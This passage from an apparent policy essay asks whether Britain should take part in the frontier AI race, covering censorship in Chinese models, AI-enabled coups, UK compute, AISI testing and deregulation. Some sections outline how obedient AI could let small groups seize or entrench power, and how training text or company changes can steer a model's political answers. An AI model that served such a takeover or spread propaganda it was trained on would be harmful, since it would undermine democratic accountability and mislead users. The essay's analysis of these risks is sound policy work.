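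America's lead in frontier AI has not prevented China from doing all this, much of it with older and simpler systems. To support the race argument, the evidence has to show that a Chinese lead would make things worse, perhaps because China would have better tools to sell and other countries would have fewer alternatives. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about AI that nobody has built yet.

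### Political bias in models

A leader could also spread its values through the models that other countries use. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard for applying these rules requires developers to test each model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable".

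Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and generally repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a stock phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable", and as completely inaccurate if it failed to give the key facts.

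DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of questions asked in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese state custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Chinese models might do badly for reasons other than censorship, such as weaker engineering or training text that rarely mentions these subjects. To check, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on a separate set of 30 less sensitive questions. Deliberate censorship explains this pattern better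 than a lack of ability. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Also, three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

The effect on foreign users may be small. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Developers may also be able to remove the censorship. An American company, CTGT, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed they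 existed. The test covered only one pair of models, and CTGT has an interest in the result because it sells distilled models. Other countries could also lose the chance to retrain Chinese models if China took the lead and stopped publishing them.

American models also absorb some of Beijing's views. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese-language part of a large public training dataset closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That was about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The researchers then gave a small open model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also answered questions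 about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. An American lead would therefore not keep Chinese propaganda out of AI, though American developers would be free to remove it.

### A regime that nobody could remove

Aschenbrenner fears that a victorious China could make totalitarian rule permanent, which is a much larger claim than any about biased chatbots. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on how small groups could seize power, explains how this might happen. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, and has to keep enough of them loyal because they can refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, the dictator would no longer need their consent, and a popular uprising would have nobody inside the government to win over.

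Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and concluded that the censorship system still needs people for cultural and political judgement. They expect better AI to reduce that need, but replacing censors would be far short of replacing an army. The fear of permanent rule rests on a sound argument about why dictatorships fall, but nobody has yet seen AI remove a dictatorship's need for people to carry out its orders.

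The Chinese government also would not have to lead the world in AI to entrench itself at home. It would need AI good enough to control its own citizens, and a system seven months behind the best American one might be enough. An American lead would help those citizens only if Washington used it against their government. Amodei has proposed something like this, according to The Decoder, with democracies using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The stronger reason to fear a Chinese lead is that Beijing might extend its control to other countries, but that would require a decisive advantage, which a lead of months may not provide.

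### The same power inside a democracy

Obedient AI would be as useful to a president as to a dictator. *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and argues that the danger extends to established democracies. Generals can protect a constitution by refusing illegal orders, but not if the government can use obedient AI instead.

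Company executives don't have to win an election. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, has called AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He pointed out that they control the data centres, understand the models best and can reach hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. In one small case, Waight and colleagues note, Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic.

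Amodei proposes that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Working with an elected government's armed forces is not repression, but a company that sells to the state has less freedom to decide which uses go too far.

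The possibility of a takeover weakens the case for a democratic lead by less than one might expect. In the earlier illustration, a rival's lead was half as good as a democracy's, and a leading power could accept up to about a 36% risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that a small group takes over after a democratic victory, and that this would be as bad as a rival's lead. A democratic lead is then worth

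0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 27%. It would fall further if racing itself made a takeover more likely, for example by putting the best AI into one secret government project.

A democracy may also change its values between deciding to race and winning. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of advanced AI to report their safety tests, and his administration treated discrimination and invasions of privacy as safety problems. In 2025 President Trump revoked that framework and called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Anyone who had supported an American lead because of Biden's civil-rights protections was then supporting a lead under different priorities.

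One of the best reasons to trust a democracy is that voters can undo a bad decision. But they lose this protection if the winner of the AI race holds power permanently. The values that mattered would then be those of whoever held office, or ran the leading company, at the moment of victory, and no government deciding to race today can know who that will be.

### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

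Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that today's political differences would matter much after a radical transformation. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he imagines a singularity in which AI fits thousands of years of progress into a few years and people remain in control of it. Wealth would be so abundant that rulers would have little reason to fight over it. Alexander argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with such technology. The ruler would only have to be decent enough not to ruin things, and Alexander thinks Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, all pass that test. He would not reduce humanity's chance of survival to replace one of them with another.

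If there has to be a race, Alexander wants the "good guys" to win, though he would prefer that everyone cooperate. In the case he describes, somebody has worked out how to make AI safe, and the good guys are the people who would use that solution, so a democracy that cut corners on safety would not count.

His account of the camps is too simple. Governments also repress people out of ideology or habit, and a ruler who has nothing to fear from a minority also has no need to listen to it. His argument also covers only extreme cases. He thinks that nobody wins the race if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology like electricity, and that the winner's politics hardly matter if it brings a singularity. But AI might fall between the two, strong enough to keep a government in power for generations but not to end scarcity. The difference between an autocracy and a democracy would then matter a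 great deal, because people would live with their rulers' values for all that time.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country treats its own people, whereas outsiders should ask whether it is aggressive. The essay quotes Amodei's concession that the Chinese people would be the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. China's exports weaken this objection because they can harm people in other countries, although foreign governments choose to buy them. Ryan and colleagues also report that China wants to monitor minority languages in countries that belong to the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. Such monitoring is closer to a direct threat, but still far short of conquest. The same question applies to the United States, and a country allied with neither power might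 reasonably hope that neither wins.

### Whose values are "our values"?

British ministers who appeal to "our values" rarely say whose values they mean. If the leader in AI is going to be American, the phrase could have three meanings.

| Whose values | What they include | Would an American lead protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies in general | Fair elections, independent courts, a free press | Probably, while American institutions hold |
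| The United States | The priorities of the government of the day | Yes, until voters choose another government |
| Britain | Its own rules on matters such as tax and online safety | Only where Washington agrees or doesn't interfere |

Britain and the United States have disagreed openly about technology this year. Britain kept its digital services tax despite American pressure, and in June it announced a ban on social media for under-16s that goes further than Australia's. The American embassy warned that the ban would burden American firms, and Trump has signed an executive order against the "overseas extortion" of American technology companies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports these disputes and calls the two countries "commercially entwined but normatively estranged". A technology deal that promised £150 billion of investment in Britain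 is reportedly on hold.

These disagreements are real but limited. A dispute over a tax or a teenager's phone is far less serious than one over whether police may jail people for their opinions, and on the latter Britain is much closer to the United States than to China. Britain also differs from other democracies on some of these rules, as the comparison with Australia shows, so appealing to "democratic values" cannot settle what the rules should be.

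China's record at home, its exports and the behaviour of its models all support the claim that it matters whether those who control powerful AI answer to voters and courts. This gives Britain good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But the competitive-race argument also assumes that a Chinese lead would be permanent or reach far beyond China, that an American winner would stay accountable, and that "our values" means the same thing in London and Washington. If British and American values are close enough, an American lead already protects them from autocracies. Ministers who say the values differ enough for Britain to need its own frontier models also have to explain what Britain fears from an American lead.

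## What difference can the UK make by taking part?

The race argument works for Britain only if British participation changes something. It might change who leads in AI, how safe the leading systems are, or how well Britain copes with systems built elsewhere. Ministers tend to start with who leads, which is the hardest of the three for a middle power to affect. In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, warned against leaving AI to countries "whose values may differ from ours", according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*.

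### How much AI does Britain have?

As Technology Secretary, Kendall wrote in her essay *24 Months* that Britain has the third-largest pool of AI talent and the third-largest number of data centres in the world. But the United States and China together host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models between them, while the rest of the world released 13.

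Ownership is concentrated too. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A data centre in the UK may well belong to one of them.

The government has committed £2 billion to expanding British computing capacity twenty-fold by 2030, which means roughly doubling it every year. But Kendall writes that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year for over a decade. At the lower rate, it would grow 256-fold in four years, about 13 times the British target. The trend may slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for Britain just to keep its present distance from the frontier.

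The UK government invests in British AI companies mainly through the £500 million Sovereign AI fund. In a speech on 16 April, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) announced two direct investments but named only one of the companies, Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. The fund had also signed five deals giving it first refusal when a company next raises money. Six start-ups got time on government supercomputers, according to Verdict's *UK announces Sovereign AI fund to fast-track domestic AI startups*.

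The table converts British commitments into hours of spending by five American technology companies, which expect to invest $764 billion in 2026. It uses Verdict's exchange rate of $675 million to £500 million. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* gives the two Budget figures.

| British commitment | Amount | Time the five American companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
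| Expanding computing capacity by 2030 | £2bn | About 31 hours |
| Sovereign AI fund | £500m | Under 8 hours |
| Extra money for AISI, October 2026 Budget | £120m | Under 2 hours |
| Extra money for the Sovereign AI fund, same Budget | £60m | Under 1 hour |

The American total includes ordinary cloud services, and nobody designed a venture fund to match it. Still, it shows what competing at the frontier would involve. Laboratories rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but the fund's offer of computing time gives another comparison. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises up to a million GPU hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip. If a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, a million hours gives

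4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a seventh of the threshold for "advanced" AI in the American bill, and leading models passed that threshold some time ago. The fund's usual investment of £1 million to £10 million suits a young company that needs engineers and customers but would not pay for a rival to GPT-6 Astra.

Private investment was supposed to supply much larger sums, but the £150 billion deal with the United States, which Chatham House calls a high-water mark, has stalled. Other plans are waiting for electricity. Developers have applied to connect roughly 73 gigawatts of data centres to the grid, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*. That is more than the country uses at its peak, so most cannot be built soon. Forecasts of Britain's importance in AI are likely to be much too high if they count announcements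 and applications.

### A frontier laboratory in London

Britain already takes part in frontier development in the sense that Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, has its headquarters in London. British universities supply some of its researchers, its staff pay British taxes, and British law applies to their work there.

But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so an American company decides which models DeepMind trains, where to keep the weights and who may use them. The US government can put pressure on that company. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That reason also applies to Google, wherever its engineers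 work.

Narayan has said that Britain reduces the risk from AI only by building it at home, "shaped by our values". But DeepMind shows that AI can be built in Britain without Britain being able to shape it. Britain could restrict DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move much of it to California, along with many of the researchers. A British withdrawal would then lose Britain the laboratory, while the work continued elsewhere. The threat of moving also limits how far a British government can push DeepMind to be more careful.

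The Sovereign AI fund has not avoided this problem. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in London in 2021. The Bennett School (2026) describes the investment as a way to build up Britain's comparative advantage in using AI to develop drugs. The investment may be good industrial policy, but it does little to make Britain independent of American owners.

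### Could Britain build a competitive model?

Llion Jones, a Welsh computer scientist, thinks Britain should not race America and China to build ever larger AI systems. He told the BBC that it makes no sense to join "because you're not going to win". Jones helped to invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and now works at Sakana AI, which he co-founded in Tokyo. eWeek's *UK Urged to Rethink Its Role in Global AI Race* (2025) reports his remarks.

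The figures above support him. Britain could probably follow the leaders with much less computing power than they use, by learning from better models or adapting open ones. Those who disagree with him usually make this argument and cite China, which stays within six or seven months of the leaders with a sixteenth of their computing power. A British model half a year or more behind might be useful to hospitals and ministries, but it would not decide whether a democracy or an autocracy led. The earlier middle-power calculation allowed one percentage point for an effect on who led, and nothing in Britain's present spending suggests that a British model would add even that much.

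Jones proposes giving companies and universities the money and freedom to try methods that the large laboratories neglect. He calls this a longer bet and says that if it pays off, "you're back in the race". ECFR similarly argues for betting on other approaches to AI, including robotics. The bet costs relatively little, and a breakthrough could make Britain matter far more than its spending suggests.

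Jones and his colleagues at Google published the Transformer in 2017, and rivals from OpenAI to DeepSeek built on it. To gain an advantage from a better method, a country would have to keep it secret or have enough chips to exploit it before richer competitors did. Even then, the discovery might help whoever has the most computing power more than the country that made it.

The government's scientific advisers don't recommend building a competitor to the American models either. The Council for Science and Technology warned Narayan in October 2026 that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the council wanted Britain to keep its access to the best foreign systems and to explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public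 services. Such a model would be a form of insurance, and its builders could judge it by whether it worked well in a hospital.

### Holding something that others need

A country also has power if it controls something that others cannot easily replace, as the Netherlands does through ASML's chip-making machines. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four approaches open to middle powers.

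Britain's best hope here is chip design. Kendall points to Inmos, a chip company that the government backed in the 1970s. Its former staff later helped build Arm, whose designs are now used in 99% of smartphones. She describes the government's backing as a single brave decision that brought benefits decades later. But such an asset can leave British control, as Arm did when the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2016. SoftBank later listed it in New York.

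In November 2026 the Sovereign AI fund and the state-owned British Business Bank backed Fractile, which designs chips for running AI models. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the funding round at more than £500 million and Fractile's valuation at over £5 billion. Fractile raised as much in this one round as the whole Sovereign AI fund started with. Most of its named investors are American, including Alphabet's CapitalG.

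Fractile would give Britain leverage if other countries came to depend on its chips and had no substitute. ASML has no competitor for its best machines, whereas Fractile has to win customers from Nvidia and many others. Cheaper and faster chips could make Fractile successful, but its customers could still buy elsewhere if the British government tried to restrict sales. Britain also has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, so a British design still depends on a foreign manufacturer. The Cabinet Office presents the investment as a way to reduce dependence on overseas supply chains, and the investment can do that for chip design.

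All of this requires a scarce product that the government could withhold without destroying the company that makes it, but it doesn't require frontier development at home. Britain may eventually have such a product, but it would be a mistake to assume that a promising start-up already provides one.

### Testing other people's models

Britain can most plausibly claim to affect AI safety through AISI. Since 2023 it has tested AI companies' models, often before their release, under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help, and several use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models.

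If a company fixes a flaw that AISI has found, everyone who uses the model benefits. In the earlier illustration, cutting the chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point would help a middle power as much as raising the chance of a democratic lead by a full point. Nobody has measured AISI's effect on the risk of catastrophe. American agencies and charities test the same models, so Britain contributes only by finding flaws that they would have missed or found later.

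AISI is well placed to find them, since Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government body of its kind. But it has no legal power to demand a model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so AISI did not get it, though it did test GPT-6 Astra before release. After the White House made its request in September, Britain took 17 days to get the policy reversed. AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models but said a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

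Building frontier models in Britain would not give AISI a right to see American ones, which would still be the most capable and probably the most dangerous. A British law could make testing a condition of selling AI in Britain. Companies might then release models late there, or not at all, and the law would not cover a model that its maker used only inside an American laboratory.

A British champion might even make access harder to get. American companies share unreleased models with AISI partly because it doesn't compete with them, and they might hesitate if the same government were backing a serious rival. AISI and the Sovereign AI fund are already not fully separate, as ITPro reported that some of the fund's staff would come from AISI. This hardly matters while the fund writes small cheques to start-ups, but it would matter more if Britain tried to build a competitor to Claude.

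Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI depended less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies win business, and that it work on ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. They think AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither superpower. The verification work could help make an international agreement possible, and Britain could do it without building a frontier model.

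### Access for defence and public services

A country that uses AI in its armed forces and hospitals needs to know that nobody will switch it off. According to Chatham House, the American government temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 earlier this year, apparently at the President's sole discretion. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that officials in Westminster worry about an American "kill switch". British defence plans allocate more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and the same article predicts that the reliance on American technology will continue.

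For most uses, Britain can protect itself without reaching the frontier. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Patients would barely notice if the software that summarised their records were six months out of date. A public service could keep an open-weight model on British computers and switch to it if an American supplier cut off access. An industry taskforce has asked the government to require such fallbacks, beginning with healthcare.

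For cyber defence, an open model several months behind would be a much weaker substitute, because an attacker with a better model can find flaws that the defender's model misses. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that a central monitoring service cut the average time to fix them from 50 days to eight. In October a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, took 32 government services offline for a time, and British experts worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaw, to contain it.

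The best argument for frontier development at home is that a British model as good as the best American one would give the armed forces and cyber defenders more secure access than any contract could. The argument assumes that Britain can build such a model, but its budgets are probably too small. A British model six months behind would offer about the same protection as an open model that Britain could adapt for far less money. Britain can get closer to guaranteed access by persuading American companies to let it run their models on British computers, though the US government could still block the next version.

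| Way of taking part | What it could change | Does it need frontier development at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a competitive model | Who leads, if Britain could keep up | Yes |
| Supplying something others need | Britain's bargaining power, and perhaps a rival's pace | No |
| Testing models and shaping rules | How safe foreign models are | No, but it needs access and expertise |
| Assuring access for defence and public services | How exposed Britain is to a foreign decision | No for most uses; for cyber defence it would help, if Britain could afford it |

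### Does capability bring leverage?

Kendall would object to this division, because she thinks capability in one area brings influence in others. In *24 Months* she wrote that Britain needed globally leading companies if it was to have "a seat at the table". Her example is social media, where none of the big platforms developed in Britain. Ministers who want to protect children therefore have to negotiate with firms whose headquarters and lawmakers are overseas. She also argued that a country has "outsourced part of its defence" if it needs foreign help to operate, test and protect its most advanced AI.

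She is right that a company is easier to influence when its directors, staff and assets are in the country. But Britain could announce its ban on social media for under-16s without hosting a single large platform, because companies want to sell to British customers. A government can get leverage from a rich market, expertise that others respect or a product they need. She also mentions three abilities in her warning about defence, and Britain can have all of them without training a model itself.

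The dispute over AISI's access was a small test of British leverage. Ministers lobbied Washington, and Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland with helping to secure the breakthrough. The companies also value AISI's work, which may have helped. Britain succeeded without a model of its own that it could threaten to use instead. But an ally that has to ask each time has less leverage than Kendall wanted, and her worry about that was reasonable.

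Kendall's remedy was to build a British company worth a trillion pounds. Fractile, worth a little over £5 billion, would have to grow about 200-fold to reach that. That doesn't make the ambition foolish, because governments can't know in advance which company will become the next Arm. But the leverage would come later, while most of the choices about frontier AI that worry Kendall fall within the 24 months in her title. Burnham scrapped her department in July, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026), but his government has kept the fund and added to it.

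### Could middle powers build together?

If Britain is too small to make a difference alone, it might join other countries. The think tank ECFR proposes a club of AI middle powers that would share the cost of frontier development, and lists the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as possible members. The think tank considers catching up too expensive for any one of them. ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* adds that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American backing, lacks the scale to resist pressure from countries it depends on for AI.

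The Institute for Progress formula used earlier to estimate the American lead over China gives a rough idea of what a club could do. Suppose its members controlled all the computing power outside the United States and China, about 10% of the world's, and gave all of it to one project. Against the 70% that American cloud companies control, they would be outmatched by 7 to 1, and the formula gives

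13 × (log 7 / log 16) ≈ 9 months.

With only a tenth of that computing power, they would be outmatched 70 to 1 and end up about 20 months behind. Copying from stronger models might make up part of the lag. The two percentages come from different sources and count slightly different things, and much of the equipment in these countries belongs to American firms, so the shorter lag is close to the best the club could hope for.

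So the club could probably build a respectable model but not take the lead. Its members would have to decide who hosted the computers, who could use the model in a crisis and who paid when costs rose. They might still think it worthwhile because none of them would need permission from Washington or Beijing to use it, though that is a reason to build sovereign AI rather than to race.

Cooperation on rules and safety is cheaper. In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign, and argues that it should lead such efforts and specialise in AI security. The signatories included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as Australia and Canada, so the group was not limited to democracies. Countries that disagree about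 free speech may still agree that nobody should release an AI system that helps people make a pathogen.

The United States already leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains that has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites this as a sign that middle powers still join American schemes when they have not built their own.

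### An argument that every middle power can make

A Canadian, French or Japanese minister could make the same case for their own country that Narayan's speech makes for the UK. Each country has talented researchers, democratic values and a fear of dependence. France has Mistral, a company that trains its own models, and Japan makes many of the materials and machines that chip factories need. RUSI thinks scale is the basic constraint on both Britain and Canada.

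The argument could still be right even though every country can make it, just as every voter can say that voting matters and together they decide the election. But good values and a fear of China are not enough, because they apply equally to a country whose participation would change nothing. Each government also has to name something that would be missing without it. The Dutch can name ASML. Britain can make a fair case for AISI, though the institute becomes easier to replace each year as similar ones spread. Britain would struggle to make the case for a British language model when France already has a model of its own.

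When a project needs a minimum number of countries, any one of them can decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose ECFR's club needs five of its seven possible members. Britain's choice is decisive if exactly four of the other six join. If each of those six has an independent 50% chance of joining, that happens about 23% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, it happens only about 3% of the time, because the club will almost certainly go ahead without Britain.

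Britain's participation therefore matters most in joint projects whose success is uncertain. Norway and Finland were able to publish their statement without Britain's signature. A group that had to pay for data centres would find it harder to do without Britain, one of the richest countries that could join.

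## Does the argument speed up the race it describes?

A country can affect the AI race through its stated reasons for taking part as well as the models it builds. Critics conclude that the race argument can justify acceleration without limit, because Chinese officials can make it as easily as American ones. They fear governments will provoke each other into spending more, drop safety rules that seem to slow them down, and keep raising the amount of AI they consider enough.

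The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays published in June 2026, raises this objection throughout. Its contributors worry less about whether the arms-race story is accurate than about its power to make itself true. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the essays and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the story "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She thinks leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race, with a finish line nobody can locate, will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

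### Preparations that look like threats

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to others, who respond in kind, leaving everyone less safe even if nobody wants a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of an AI race creates this dilemma because each country's investment signals aggressive intent to the other. The other country's response then looks like proof that the threat was real.

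Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents the American half of this process and traces American fears to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence supplier Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

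There is less evidence from China. In 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 began by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests how American rhetoric could speed up Chinese development by weakening the people who want to slow it down.

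None of this proves that China has spent more because of what Americans said. Its leaders adopted their AI plan before most of the American speeches, and American export controls would give them a reason to make their own chips even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, acknowledges that Beijing's internal debates are closed to outsiders, so scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and changes in its rules.

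American progress can also speed up China's without any talk of a race. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson point out that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

### The missile gap

The United States once raced to close a missile gap that did not exist. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Afterwards, many Americans believed that the Soviets were building missiles faster than the United States and would soon have far more.

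The table compares estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had around mid-1961. The three figures from before the correction come from the 1959 national estimate and a 1961 CIA paper.

| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|
| National estimate of 1959 | 140–200 |
| Air Force, before the correction | 200 |
| Army and Navy, before the correction | 50 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
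| Air Force, dissenting from that estimate | about 50 |

The correction appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a top-secret estimate that the government later declassified. Even its figure was probably too high. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union had deployed just four of its first ICBMs, at Plesetsk, north of Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later admitted they were only a "symbolic counterthreat".

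By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, concludes that the real gap favoured the United States. It attributes the mistake partly to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and Khrushchev's boasts, which alarmed the United States when he had wanted to impress it.

Still, American fears had some basis. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but that the surge in Soviet missile and space programmes caused it. In the September 1961 estimate, which cut the number of launchers so sharply, analysts also wrote that Soviet leaders probably wanted several hundred as soon as practicable, and that their future plans would depend partly on how many protected missile sites the United States built. The analysts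 could therefore see that the American response to an imaginary gap might affect how many missiles the Soviet Union built next.

Some predictions about China have been just as wrong. In 2017 Schmidt said China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. China is still six or seven months behind. Also in 2017, Transformer reports, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

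The comparison with AI is imperfect, because American officials today know that their country is ahead. They are more likely to misjudge China's intentions, for instance by assuming that it is trying to build superintelligence first. That mistake would be harder to correct, because photographs can show missile launchers but not what a data centre is being used to train.

### The race as a reason for weaker rules

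American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation long before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition could leave the country behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the argument in debates on antitrust and data privacy. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the institute lists competition with China among the main arguments against a federal privacy law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

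More recently, the argument has been used mainly against state laws. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Opponents warned on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson report that, during the campaign for the ban, a trade group's leader described it as "important in the race against China", a lobbyist said that a patchwork of state laws would slow America down, and advertisements included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

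The ban did not become law. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The argument has had more success in the White House, where President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. His adviser David Sacks said the order had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same".

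China regulates AI, although it has relaxed its rules. According to Abiri, Beijing's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept security assessments and algorithm registration. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Much of what remains is political censorship, so the rules are weak evidence that China takes AI safety more seriously. But they show that a country can impose burdensome requirements on its developers and stay close to the frontier.

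Abiri's name for the American position is the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country should remove rules that slow its developers, win the race, and write better rules afterwards from a position of strength. He argues that this depends on three false assumptions:

- a lead in AI will last;
- regulation slows innovation considerably;
- the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

He disputes the first assumption by saying that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But percentages are a poor measure of the gap, and Chinese models have stayed several months behind for longer than he suggests. His argument would be stronger if it focused on the source of America's lead. The country's advantage in chips and money explains much of that lead, and nobody has shown that weak regulation explains much of the rest.

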